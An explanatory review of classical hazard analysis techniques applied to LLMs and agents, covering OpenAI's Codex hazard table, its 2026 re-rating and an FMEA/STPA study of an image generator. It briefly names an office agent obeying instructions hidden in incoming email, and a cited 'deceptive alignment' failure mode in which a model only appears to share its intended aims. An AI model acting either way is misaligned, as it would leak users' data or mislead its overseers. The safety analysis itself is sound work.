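# Classical hazard analysis techniques applied to large language models and AI agents

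## Hazard analysis and the four classical techniques

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the conditions in a system that can lead to harm, and for their causes and effects. Engineers do it before any harm has occurred. The four classical techniques are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the fault tree and the bow-tie diagram. Engineers developed them for weapons, missiles, chemical plants and other machinery. Since about 2022, researchers and developers have also tried them on large language models (LLMs) and agents. LLMs are neural networks that learn from text and produce text or code in reply to a prompt. Agents are systems in which an LLM chooses and carries out steps through software tools with limited human direction. Analyzing the hazards of LLMs and agents is different from using an LLM to write hazard analyses of other machines,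 as Renu (2025) did for child car seats and brake lights in *Extracting FMEA information from publicly available datasets using large language models*.

A storage tank that can overfill can illustrate all four techniques. The tank holds a flammable solvent. A pump fills it through an inlet valve, a float sensor measures the level, and a controller shuts the valve when the sensor reads 90 per cent full. If the level still reaches 95 per cent, a separate sensor sets off an alarm and an operator stops the pump by hand. A low wall around the tank would catch a spill.

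### Basic terms

The US Department of Defense's safety standard for military equipment, *System Safety* (2012), defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event that hurts people or damages equipment, property or the environment. For the tank, the hazard is solvent still flowing in when the level is near the rim, whether or not a spill follows. Severity is how great the resulting harm could be, likelihood is the chance that it happens, and risk combines the two.

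The standard grades both on short scales. A spill that could put three workers in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million, is "critical", the second-highest of four severity categories. If the engineers expect such a spill at some time in the life of the tank, its likelihood is "occasional", and the standard's matrix rates the risk "serious". A better alarm might lower the likelihood to "remote", which would make the risk "medium".

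A control is any measure, such as an alarm or a wall, that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its effects. The Department of Defense prefers a design that removes a hazard to one that only reduces it, and prefers either to added safety devices. Under its rules, no one may record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of training or warnings.

A failure mode is a specific way that a component, function or process step can go wrong. For example, the inlet valve can jam open. The cause might be corrosion, and the effect is that solvent keeps flowing. What counts as a failure mode depends on the level of the analysis. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a fuel valve that cannot open. For the designer of the valve, this is the failure mode. For the designer of the whole fuel subsystem, it is the mechanism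 behind a larger failure, and for the designer of the actuator, which moves the valve, it is an effect. Analysts therefore have to settle the level of detail before they start.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

FMEA comes from reliability work in the US military, and accounts of its origin range from the 1940s to the late 1950s. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, someone calculated early in the Apollo programme that the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely was unacceptably low. NASA responded by turning away from numerical risk estimates, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

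The analysis works forward from a part to its consequences. A team lists every component, function or process step and the ways each could fail. It then fills in a table with one row per failure mode, recording the effect on the rest of the system, the likely causes and the existing controls.

Many teams also score each row, usually from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, or RPN:

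RPN = S × O × D

Three rows for the tank might look like this, with illustrative scores and the column of causes left out:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Existing control | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float sensor | Sticks at a low reading | Controller leaves the valve open and the tank overfills | High-level alarm | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Pipe joint | Seeps | Small puddle under the pipe | Weekly inspection | 2 | 8 | 6 | 96 |
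| Inlet valve | Jams open | Solvent keeps flowing after the command to shut | High-level alarm | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 |

The team would start with the float sensor. If the team added a second sensor and had the controller compare the two readings, a stuck float would show up quickly. The detection score might then drop from 6 to 2, which would lower the RPN from 192 to 64.

The other two rows show a well-known defect of sorting by RPN, which is that a grave failure can rank low when it is rare or easy to detect. The joint that leaks a puddle outranks the valve that could flood the site, because the joint's leak is common and hard to spot. Renu regards this as a critical disadvantage. The scores also depend on judgment, and raters will disagree unless the team has closely defined the points on each scale.

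An FMEA table contains only the failures that somebody thought of. In Renu's description of the Takata airbag recall, the failure mode was an exploding inflator, the cause was an unsuitable chemical, and the effect was metal shards flying at the passenger. This failure fits the columns of an FMEA well, but nobody predicted it at the design stage, and it led to 26 reported deaths and the recall of 67 million airbags. A basic FMEA also covers failures one at a time, so the table may omit a spill that needs two simultaneous failures.

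### HAZOP

HAZOP began at the British chemical company ICI in the 1960s. ICI already had a technique called "critical examination" for questioning management decisions, and production manager Ken Gee applied it to the design of a new phenol plant. Flavell-While recounts this in *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of the safety engineer who later promoted HAZOP. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), a team of three met three days a week for four months. Courses for people outside ICI started only in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough chemical works disaster, and the first one filled up.

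A HAZOP starts from what the designers intended to happen. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the usual procedure. A team of about five to eight people, led by an experienced chair who is independent of the plant's operator, goes through the engineering drawings pipe by pipe. The designer explains what each section is for and how it should operate. The team then works through a list of guide words, prompts such as "no" or "more". Each guide word, combined with a parameter such as flow or temperature, suggests a deviation from the intended operation. For each deviation, the team discusses the possible causes, the consequences and whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they are not, the team names a person to deal with the problem and moves on, because the meeting is meant to find problems and debating solutions would slow it down.

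*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) lists guide words adapted from the international HAZOP standard. "No" means that no part of the intention happens. "More" and "less" refer to changes in quantity. "As well as" means that the intended thing happens along with something extra, "part of" that only some of it happens, and "other than" that something quite different happens instead. "Reverse" refers to the logical opposite of the intention, and "early", "late", "before" and "after" refer to timing and order.

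For the tank, the parameter "level" and the guide word "more" give the deviation "level too high". The team might record these entries:

- Causes: the float sensor sticks; the inlet valve jams open; an operator starts a delivery larger than the space left in the tank.
- Consequence: solvent runs over the rim and may catch fire.
- Safeguards: the high-level alarm and the wall.
- Action: the instrument engineer confirms that the alarm and the controller use separate sensors.

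The third cause involves no broken part, and an analyst with only a list of components might have missed it. Applying "other than" to the contents of the tank leads the analyst to consider the delivery of the wrong chemical through working equipment. Many organisations keep ready-made lists to speed up the work. The University of Auckland's *Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) Studies* includes "high level" among its prompts, and Hydro Tasmania's *HazOpS Guidewords* (2019) lists possible causes of "no flow", from a power failure at the pump to an empty supply tank.

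HAZOP had been used well outside process plants before anyone tried it on an LLM. Guiochet applied it to a robot that helps frail people stand up and walk, and replaced flows and pressures with the conditions that must hold during each task. One condition was that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. That task had nine conditions, which with six guide words made 54 deviations to consider. The number of combinations is one of the method's drawbacks. Guiochet also warns that the results become questionable when the boundary of the study is too wide or too vague, and that no systematic procedure exists for adapting the guide words to a new field. The quality of an adaptation depends on the expertise of whoever makes it.

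### Fault trees

Fault trees come from American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s. The nuclear industry took up this kind of analysis after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, became the standard text.

A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst looks for its immediate causes, then the immediate causes of those, and stops at basic events that need no further explanation. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think small". For example, when no water comes out of a tap, the next step down the tree is "the tap is blocked" or "no water reaches the tap", and a burst main in the street comes several steps later. Logic gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur,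 while one input is enough for an OR gate.

Take "the tank overflows" as the top event. It requires that the automatic cut-off fails and that the alarm response fails, either because the alarm is silent or because the operator does not act. That is an AND gate. The automatic cut-off fails if the float sensor sticks or the inlet valve jams open, which is an OR gate. Write F for the stuck float, V for the jammed valve and R for the failed alarm response, and the whole tree reduces to one line:

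Overflow = (F or V) and R

With a probability for each basic event the tree yields a number. Suppose that for each filling of the tank the float sticks with probability 0.01, the valve jams with probability 0.005 and the alarm response fails with probability 0.05, all independently of one another. The OR gate adds the first two and subtracts their overlap:

0.01 + 0.005 − (0.01 × 0.005) = 0.01495

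The AND gate multiplies:

0.01495 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00075

That is roughly one overflow in 1,300 fillings.

The tree is also useful without numbers. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The tank's tree has two: a stuck float with a failed alarm response, and a jammed valve with a failed alarm response. No single failure floods the site, and the failed alarm response appears in both sets, so the alarm response deserves the most attention.

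Multiplying the probabilities under the AND gate is valid only if the failures are independent. If the alarm used the same float sensor as the controller, a stuck float would disable both. The stuck float would then be a cut set by itself, and the chance of an overflow would rise to a little over 0.01, nearly fourteen times the earlier figure.

Stamatelatos and colleagues also distinguish a failure from a fault, which matters for software. In their example, a drawbridge lifted at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command. The bridge responded correctly, so it did not fail, but the raised bridge is still a fault, and the attendant belongs in the fault tree. They also acknowledge the technique's limits. Each tree covers one top event and includes only the causes the analyst judged realistic, and every event in it either happens or does not.

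### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows both the causes and the consequences of a critical event. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes it as a fault tree and an event tree that meet at that event, drawing on a 2008 publication of the Center for Chemical Process Safety. An event tree runs forward in time from a starting event and branches according to whether each safety measure works.

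The analyst writes the unwanted event in the middle, here "solvent rises above the rim". Causes go on the left and consequences on the right, each joined to the event by a line, and the analyst marks the controls on these lines. The high-level alarm is a preventive control on the line from "float sensor sticks" to the overflow, since a prompt response to it stops the overflow. The wall is a control on the line from the overflow to "solvent reaches the storm drain", and it limits the damage after prevention has failed. The diagram makes it easy to see which lines have no control.

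*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries, recommends the bow-tie because it is simple and focuses on controls. The diagram's simplicity can also make it misleading. In its common form it has no AND gates, so two causes that do harm only in combination look like two separate routes to the event, and a line with three controls looks well protected even if all three depend on the same sensor.

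### STPA, the later alternative

Several of the studies in later sections compare these techniques with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An STPA analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which controllers, including people, issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst then looks for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances and for feedback that is missing or wrong. In the tank example, the controller commands the valve and gets feedback from the float sensor, while the operator commands the pump and relies on a display and an alarm. The command "open the valve" is safe when the tank is half empty but unsafe when it is full. An operator might give that command for a full tank because the screen shows the level of the tank next door, even though every component has worked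 to specification. A HAZOP team can also find this case if they think of it, but the STPA procedure directs the analyst to it. However, the STPA model of who controls what takes more work to build.

### LLMs, agents and the office example

An LLM by itself only produces text. It writes a reply piece by piece, normally with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. To make an agent, developers surround the LLM with ordinary software. The LLM receives a task and a list of tools, and writes a request to use one of them. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the LLM's input, and the LLM then writes its next request. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

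The example from here on is an office agent that works for one employee, reads that employee's mail and files, and can send messages in the employee's name. If the employee tells it to send the auditor the third-quarter figures, the agent might search the mailbox for the auditor's address, open a folder, choose a spreadsheet, write a covering note, and send the note and spreadsheet.

The terms from the tank example also apply here. The hazard is that confidential material and a tool for sending it to outsiders are in the same system. Failure modes include choosing the wrong spreadsheet, choosing the wrong recipient, and obeying an instruction that an outsider has hidden in an incoming email. The last is possible because the employee's request and the contents of the mailbox both reach the LLM as text. In all three failures the sending tool works correctly, as the drawbridge did. One control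 would be requiring the employee to approve every message before it leaves the company.

### What the techniques assume

The classical techniques suit the tank because it meets four conditions that analysts seldom need to mention. The office agent meets them only in part.

The techniques need a design intent that somebody can describe. The New South Wales Department of Planning lists a full description of the process among the key elements of a HAZOP, since analysts can only identify a deviation by comparing it with the intended operation. The intent for the tank fits in one sentence: keep the level below 90 per cent. The designers of the office agent can write such a sentence for the sending tool, but hardly for an LLM that accepts any request in ordinary language.

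The classical techniques also need separable parts, because each row of an FMEA and each basic event in a fault tree refers to a failure that an engineer can isolate. Touzet and colleagues point out that an optimisation procedure fits a current AI model to data as a whole, rather than people assembling it from components they designed and can interpret one by one. In their sample FMEA entry, the "component" is the training mechanism that is supposed to give the model acceptable aims, and the failure mode is "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share those aims but does not. An engineer cannot isolate that mechanism and test it on its own. The software around the model does have separable parts, such as the office agent's mail reader, file permissions and approval step, so an analyst can expect the classical techniques to work better on them than on the LLM.

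A third condition is a bounded operating envelope, meaning the stated users, inputs, tools and conditions within which a safety claim should hold. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of one version of a system in one configuration, with stated assumptions about outside inputs. The tank will have the same pump next year, but the office agent may have a new model next month and an extra tool the month after, and anyone in the world can send it mail.

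Numbers require past failure data as well. The usual formula for the probability that a component fails within a time t is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate. A sensor that fails on average once in 100,000 hours has a probability of about 0.01 of failing within 1,000 hours. The rate has to come from somewhere, and Stamatelatos and colleagues rank the possible sources, from records of the same component in actual use down to general reliability handbooks. They add that the rate should match the component's particular application and environment. For AI systems Touzet and colleagues find that historical data of this kind is lacking. This condition is the easiest to relax, since a HAZOP or a bow-tie needs no rates at all, and the Department of Defense accepts verbal levels such as "remote" where figures do not exist.

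Specialists disagree about how much these conditions matter. Koessler and Schuett excluded techniques first developed for hardware reliability from their review, though they allowed that these might become more relevant. They also doubted that fault trees and event trees alone could give deep insight into catastrophic risks from AI, which involve economic and political interactions as well as broken components. Touzet and colleagues, however, included both kinds of tree and FMEA among the tools developers should adapt. Both papers focus on the largest dangers of advanced AI, and a technique too simple for those dangers may still be adequate for an office agent that can send the wrong file.

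## OpenAI's hazard analysis of the Codex code generator

Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is an LLM that the company trained further on public code from GitHub to write short programs from descriptions in ordinary language. Programmers used models of this kind through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that proposes code as they type, or through an API, which lets other software send prompts to the model and receive its replies. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's hazard analysis of the API. All five authors did the work at OpenAI, so the paper is a developer's account of its own product.

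OpenAI's analysts modelled their hazard analysis on the system hazard analysis in *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition of the US Department of Defense's safety standard. In a system hazard analysis, engineers ask how the whole system, including the connections between its parts, can do harm in normal operation as well as in failure. The standard distinguishes this from a subsystem hazard analysis, in which they ask how one component affects the whole. The result is a table much like an FMEA, but each row starts from a hazard, such as biased code, instead of a failed part. This suits an LLM, which lacks separable parts. The analysts grade severity and likelihood but do not score detection.

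### Testing the model first

Khlaaf and colleagues concede that evaluating Codex's capabilities before assessing its risks may look like the wrong order. Their reason is that a conventional risk assessment takes for granted what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it fails, and nobody yet fully understood these things for LLMs that write code. An engineer analysing a storage tank, by contrast, already knows what a float sensor does and how it usually fails.

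The analysts wanted to know how hard a request Codex could handle, so they wrote test prompts based on properties that computer scientists use to describe formal specifications, such as how many variables a program has to track and whether several processes run at once. They chose these properties because the usual measures of software did not help much. Cyclomatic complexity, for example, counts the independent paths through a finished program and does not measure how hard the request was.

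Codex did fairly well with two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, even when the request was short. It produced no correct solution to any problem that required concurrent processes to share resources or synchronize. It worked best on requests that fit in one function or module, and struggled when a request spanned several modules and left the program's architecture to the model. The analysts judged that it could not handle high-level requirements for something like an aircraft. It was better at routine machine-learning code, which a user could correct with small changes.

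Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) give examples of the same weaknesses in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex. They asked Codex for a function that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four numbers. Codex's function subtracted nothing from w and returned the product of only two numbers. In another test, they asked for functions that chained simple text operations, such as changing text to lower case or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of two to three.

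The 2022 evaluation was less exact because a human expert had to interpret and classify the outputs, and the paper describes the results in words, without success rates. Changing one word in a prompt often affected whether the code was correct. The analysts' likelihood ratings were informed judgments.

### Harms, letters and decisions

To find hazards, the analysts looked at six sources:

- applications of the model, from health to government
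- alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour accords with what the user intends
- system design and implementation, including the user interface and the training data
- regulatory and legal oversight
- defence and security
- economic and environmental impacts

They also wrote new definitions of harm, because they considered the standard ones too narrow for LLMs, and named four kinds of loss. The first, "direct harm", includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property and infringement of human rights. The second is incitement, manipulation or radicalisation. The third is discriminatory harm, for example when a lender uses the model to evaluate applicants and it invisibly disadvantages one group. The fourth, "causing consequential error", covers false information that leads people or institutions into harmful mistakes, but not trivial errors such as a wrong answer about whom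 a celebrity is dating.

The analysis sorts losses into four severity categories. Category 1, "catastrophic", includes death, permanent total disability and direct harm. Category 2, "critical", includes discrimination or manipulation that may put several people in hospital, and consequential errors that affect many people. Category 3, "major", covers an injury or a consequential error that affects a few people, and category 4, "minor", covers injuries and consequential errors that cause no long-term harm. The categories omit the military standard's dollar thresholds.

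Likelihood runs from A, "frequent", through "probable", "occasional" and "remote" to E, "improbable". The number and the letter together form the hazard risk index, which determines who has to act:

| Severity | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Review |
| 2 Critical | Stop | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review |
| 3 Major | Stop | Senior decision | Senior decision | Review | Review |
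| 4 Minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" is short for "unacceptable; stop operations and rectify immediately". "Senior decision" means the risk is undesirable and upper management must accept or reject it. "Review" means the risk is acceptable with management review, and "accept" means it is acceptable without review.

The wider definitions cover harms that military engineers never had to grade, but they overlap. An abusive reply that upsets one person for an afternoon fits both category 1 and category 4. Category 1 lists direct harm beside death, and the paper gives abusive content that makes someone suffer as an example of direct harm. Category 4 includes injuries without long-term harm. If abusive replies are "occasional", two analysts could both follow the definitions, yet one would arrive at 1C and stop operations while the other would arrive at 4C and accept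 the risk without review.

Khlaaf and colleagues explain that they rated likelihood with letters because numerical data on systems like Codex were not always available. They were following military practice. *MIL-STD-882C* lets engineers derive a letter from research, analysis and the safety record of similar systems. The main change was to use capability tests instead, because Codex had no similar systems with a long record. Each hazard's likelihood rating was therefore tied to what the model could do at the time.

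The meaning of each probability letter also depends on whether it applies to a single item or a whole fleet, and the standard defines each level for both. A "remote" event is unlikely in the life of one aircraft, but engineers can reasonably expect it somewhere in the fleet. An API that serves every customer from one model could count as either a single item or a fleet, and the paper does not specify which definition applies.

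### The three published rows

The paper prints three sample rows from the analysis. They appear here in shortened form, with the decision that the index attaches to each rating:

| Hazard | Main controls | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use Codex to build safety-critical systems, such as weapons | Rate limits; limits on generating nested and helper functions | 1E, review | 3E, review |
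| Codex writes code that encodes bias | Usage policies; blocked completions; documentation; curated training data | 2B, stop | 2C, senior decision |
| Codex adds further bugs to code that already has bugs | Code analysis tools; training against malicious suggestions; documentation | 2B, stop | 2C, senior decision |

In the first row, someone gives Codex a high-level description of an aerospace or weapons system and gets back working parts of it. The controls leave the likelihood at E and lower the severity from 1 to 3. This is odd, because a rate limit might slow the building of a weapon but would not make the finished weapon less deadly. In the military standard, severity is the worst credible outcome, so a control of this kind would normally change the likelihood instead. E is already the lowest likelihood, which may be why the analysts changed the severity. The change makes no difference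 under their own rules, since 1E and 3E both call for management review.

The second row has more evidence behind it. Chen and colleagues gave Codex the opening line of a function for classifying people by gender, and the completions often treated gender as binary. With a similar opening for race, some completions included only "white", "black" and "none". Commenting on the 2B rating, the analysts note that the distribution of the harm matters as well as its severity and likelihood, since it can fall mainly on one group. But the index doesn't account for distribution, so two hazards with the same number and letter get the same decision even if one harm is spread thinly over all users and the other is concentrated on a minority.

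Chen and colleagues had run an experiment relevant to the third row. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. They then tested Codex on 158 problems, placing either three correct solutions or three buggy ones in the prompt before each problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, although its results after the correct ones showed that it could do better. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little, and the gap between the two conditions grew with model size. The analysts feared that such an assistant would spread security flaws through a codebase and expose the people who use the finished software.

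Read literally, a 2B rating requires the company to stop operations. The controls move both hazards from 2B to 2C, which allows operations to continue if upper management accepts the risk. Nobody had measured this reduction, and Khlaaf and colleagues write that how far each control lowers the index "is still an open question". To verify the controls, their table prescribes red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, as well as human evaluation and repeated capability tests. The paper reports no results from these checks. They also acknowledge that formal verification, the most rigorous way to analyse a program, would not work for dynamically typed languages, which include Python, the language Codex handled best. Simpler code scanners can still be used, but they find fewer kinds of mistake.

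### Hazards outside the model

Many of the other hazards in the paper don't involve faulty output. One is over-reliance, which the analysts also call "falling asleep at the wheel". A programmer who has accepted many good suggestions may not read the next one, and a novice may be unable to tell a correct solution from one that only looks correct. The proposed controls include highlighting model-written code and adding a delay between suggestions to encourage people to read them.

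Under legal oversight, the analysts ask who is liable if the model reproduces code under a restrictive licence. They also note that foreign products with 25 per cent or more of controlled US content can fall under American export rules, and that these rules might extend to software written with Codex. The economic hazards include lost programming jobs and a widening gap between people or countries with access to such tools and those without. An FMEA that started from components would probably have missed most of these hazards. The list of six sources led the analysts to them but did not help estimate how likely each one was.

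By contrast, researchers could test for insecure code. Chen and colleagues asked several sizes of Codex to create encryption keys and related settings, and collected about 30,000 samples. The models frequently chose settings that cryptographers agree people should avoid, such as keys that are too short, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers also tested for typosquatting, in which attackers publish harmful software under a misspelling of a popular package's name. Codex rarely suggested a harmful package unprompted, but it would complete a misspelled name if a programmer typed the start of it.

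The paper proposes controls well beyond those in the three rows. For example, the software around the model could refuse to complete "f" as "female" but allow it once the user has typed "fem", because the intention is then clearer. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing among the controls by the British rule that residual risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which weighs a measure's safety benefit against its cost. Applying the rule requires some idea of the benefit, and the analysts again lacked measurements of it.

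### Re-rating the rows in 2026

The analysts rated the first row 1E because Codex could not write code beyond "tightly specified, constrained problem instances or narrow tasks". They expected the risk to rise as models advanced. They prescribed continuous evaluation of the model's capabilities while the product was in use, so anyone can repeat the rating with later evidence.

The reason no longer holds for coding agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic in which 16 agents, all running the model Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini specified what the compiler had to do and some aspects of its design, but not how to build it. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, and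 the compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor. Codex had failed at this kind of request, which calls for a large program of many modules from a high-level description.

Carlini put most of his effort into tests that kept the agents on course, and used an established compiler as a reference for correct behaviour. New features often broke old ones, and the agents fell back on the established compiler for one stage of starting Linux on some processors. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and, as Willison reports, found it "a competent textbook implementation". A weapons designer would have no ready-made reference like the established compiler to test against. But the first row is about people who want to cause harm, and they may accept lower reliability than an aviation regulator would.

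Broader measurements also show that coding models have improved. According to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026), the question in 2021 was whether a model could plausibly complete one function, while by 2026 the best agents could resolve about four out of five real problems that users had reported in established software projects. METR, a research organisation, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. One of its researchers wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks of around five hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

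These results remove the reason for the E, but they do not supply a new letter. The likelihood that someone builds a deadly system with a coding agent also depends on who wants to, what else they need besides software, and how often the model refuses to help. An analyst can still work out what each possible letter would mean:

| Likelihood | Severity 1, without the controls | Severity 3, with the controls |
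|---|---|---|
| E, improbable | 1E, review | 3E, review |
| D, remote | 1D, senior decision | 3D, review |
| C, occasional | 1C, stop | 3C, senior decision |

Raising the likelihood from E to D moves the decision from routine review to upper management, and raising it to C stops operations. The controls made no difference to the decision at E, but they determine it at D and C, so it matters whether they still work. A limit on generating helper functions would make a modern coding agent useless, because its job is to write many functions that call one another. Rate limits are still possible, but Carlini's agents produced 140 million tokens (the short pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes) for $20,000, and a limit low enough to prevent that would also block ordinary large customers. If neither control applies, the severity returns to 1. A new analysis would need other controls and would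 have to explain why they reduce severity rather than likelihood.

Ratings of this kind can also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, it would more than triple between annual reviews. "Continuous evaluation" would have to mean re-rating the hazards with each major model, but in 2022 the analysts did not set an interval for re-rating or name a test result that would trigger it.

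The third row has held up much better. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether current agents copy security flaws from the code around them. In one experiment, they removed a piece of code from real software projects and asked agents to rewrite it. Each project had two versions, which differed only in how secure similar code elsewhere in the project was. Across 20 such pairs, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 per cent lower in the less secure version. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications in 96 tasks, and insecure applications in the same repository lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 per cent.

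When asked to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9 per cent of the time, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. Security warnings in the prompt reduced the copying but did not stop it, much as the instruction to Codex had helped only a little. Codex received the bad examples in its prompt, whereas the agents found them while exploring the project. Still, the hazard persists in far more capable models, and more people are exposed to it. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68 per cent used coding agents daily at work. These results do not support a letter lower than B before controls.

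The first hazard was unlikely because the model was weak, so its rating became outdated as models improved. The third hazard came from the model's tendency to continue in the style of the surrounding code, which greater ability has not removed.

### The limits of a self-published example

Khlaaf and colleagues call their table an "illustrative view" and include only a simplified sample of hazards because they lacked space for a full list. Readers cannot tell how many hazards the full analysis contained, how many were rated "stop", or what upper management decided about hazards rated 2C. They recommend a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law, but do not report whether different members gave the same hazard the same rating. Chen and colleagues likewise caution that their discussion of hazards is not a full account of any product's safety features.

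The 2022 paper cannot establish that the technique found more than an informal review would have. The 2021 paper also covers over-reliance, insecure code, bias and the effects on jobs, in ordinary prose and without a risk index. All five people who wrote the 2022 paper also co-wrote the earlier one, so the overlap in findings is not independent confirmation either. A fair comparison would need a second team, working without the table, and a record of the problems that later occurred in use. The analysis also covers an API that accepts arbitrary prompts, so its operating envelope is almost unbounded. Khlaaf later argued that an assessment of an AI system needs a defined operating envelope.

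The paper shows that people can fill in a military-style hazard table for an LLM, and that the table is most useful when they write down the reasons for their ratings. The explanation beside the 1E rating let readers see, four years later, that the rating no longer applied. The third row gives only "2B", so readers have to look for the supporting evidence in the earlier paper.

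## Failure modes and effects analyses of AI products

The Codex table starts from hazards, which avoids the problem that an LLM has no separable parts. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues at McGill University and Google Research avoided it another way. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), they applied the ordinary FMEA procedure to the work that people and software do around a model. They studied a product that generates images from text. They also ran STPA on the same material, so the study compares the two techniques.

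### A text-to-image product, analysed twice

People who carry out an FMEA usually have inside knowledge of the system, but Rismani and colleagues had to gather it first. They held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, who described how they used image generators and what had gone wrong. They also interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, and read published material. The lead author then did one FMEA and one STPA for each of three scopes, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented on the drafts.

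| Scope | What it covered | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Six filtering steps that turn source data into a training set | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | A prompt filter, the image model and a filter for finished images | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker who generates images for a client's storyboard | 11 | 9 |

In STPA, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are unsafe commands, including those given too late or not at all. Both columns happen to total 47. The analysts did not try to make their lists complete, so the totals cannot show which technique finds more.

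For data processing, the researchers took the filtering steps from the public documentation of Parti, a Google image model. For each filter, they asked how it might fail completely, remove too little, remove too much or do something unintended. Ten of the 22 failure modes they identified concerned image quality and how well images matched the text. The other 12 had clear social or ethical consequences, such as sexual images of real people who had not consented.

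One of the six steps removes text that is not in English. The analysts noticed that such a filter might also remove English words that are new or used only by certain social groups. A model trained on the remaining text might be unable to draw what those words refer to. New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the product could work worst for artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this failure discussed publicly. The FMEA led to it through a routine question about the filter. It would be hard to find by testing the finished model, because the testers would have to think of the missing words themselves.

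In the integration scope, the analysts similarly found that a prompt filter may catch banned words in English but miss Arabic written in Latin letters. In the use scope, one failure mode was the artist selecting images that could harm a particular audience. The analysts added that some art is meant to provoke, so whether this is a failure depends on the artist's intent, which varies from user to user with a general-purpose image generator.

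STPA also identified failures in how teams coordinate. The analysts modeled two teams as controllers: a "responsible ML" team that sets requirements for the filters, and a product team that builds the product. In one unsafe control action, the responsible ML team delivers its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them. A feedback path was also missing. The product team adjusted the image model without seeing results from the filters the other team had designed, so it might set the wrong limits on the model. An FMEA that examines the filters one by one can easily miss both problems, since every filter may work as designed. Published research rarely covers them either, because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

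STPA also revealed the English-word problem, but this is weak confirmation because the same person led both analyses. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA earlier in development, since relations between teams are harder to change than a single processing step. They think the group in charge of a process can do its own FMEA, while STPA requires people who see the whole system.

All of this worked without internal details of the image model. In the integration FMEA, the model was a single component with one function, to generate 16 images per prompt, and its failure modes were problems a user could observe, such as a long wait. Rismani and colleagues found it hard to break a model's architecture into components for FMEA or into control loops for STPA, and left that as an open problem. Their success therefore supports only the claim that people can apply unmodified FMEA to an AI product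 if they divide up the process around the model.

It is also unclear how much the technique itself contributed. The researchers had shown the artists a list of known types of harm and asked which ones they expected. The analysts then used the workshop material as input, so some rows may have come from the artists instead of the FMEA procedure. Readers can also inspect only part of the result. The paper's tables contain nine of the 47 failure modes, and its appendix prints the same eight unsafe control actions under both data processing and integration.

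### A ready-made table for training pipelines

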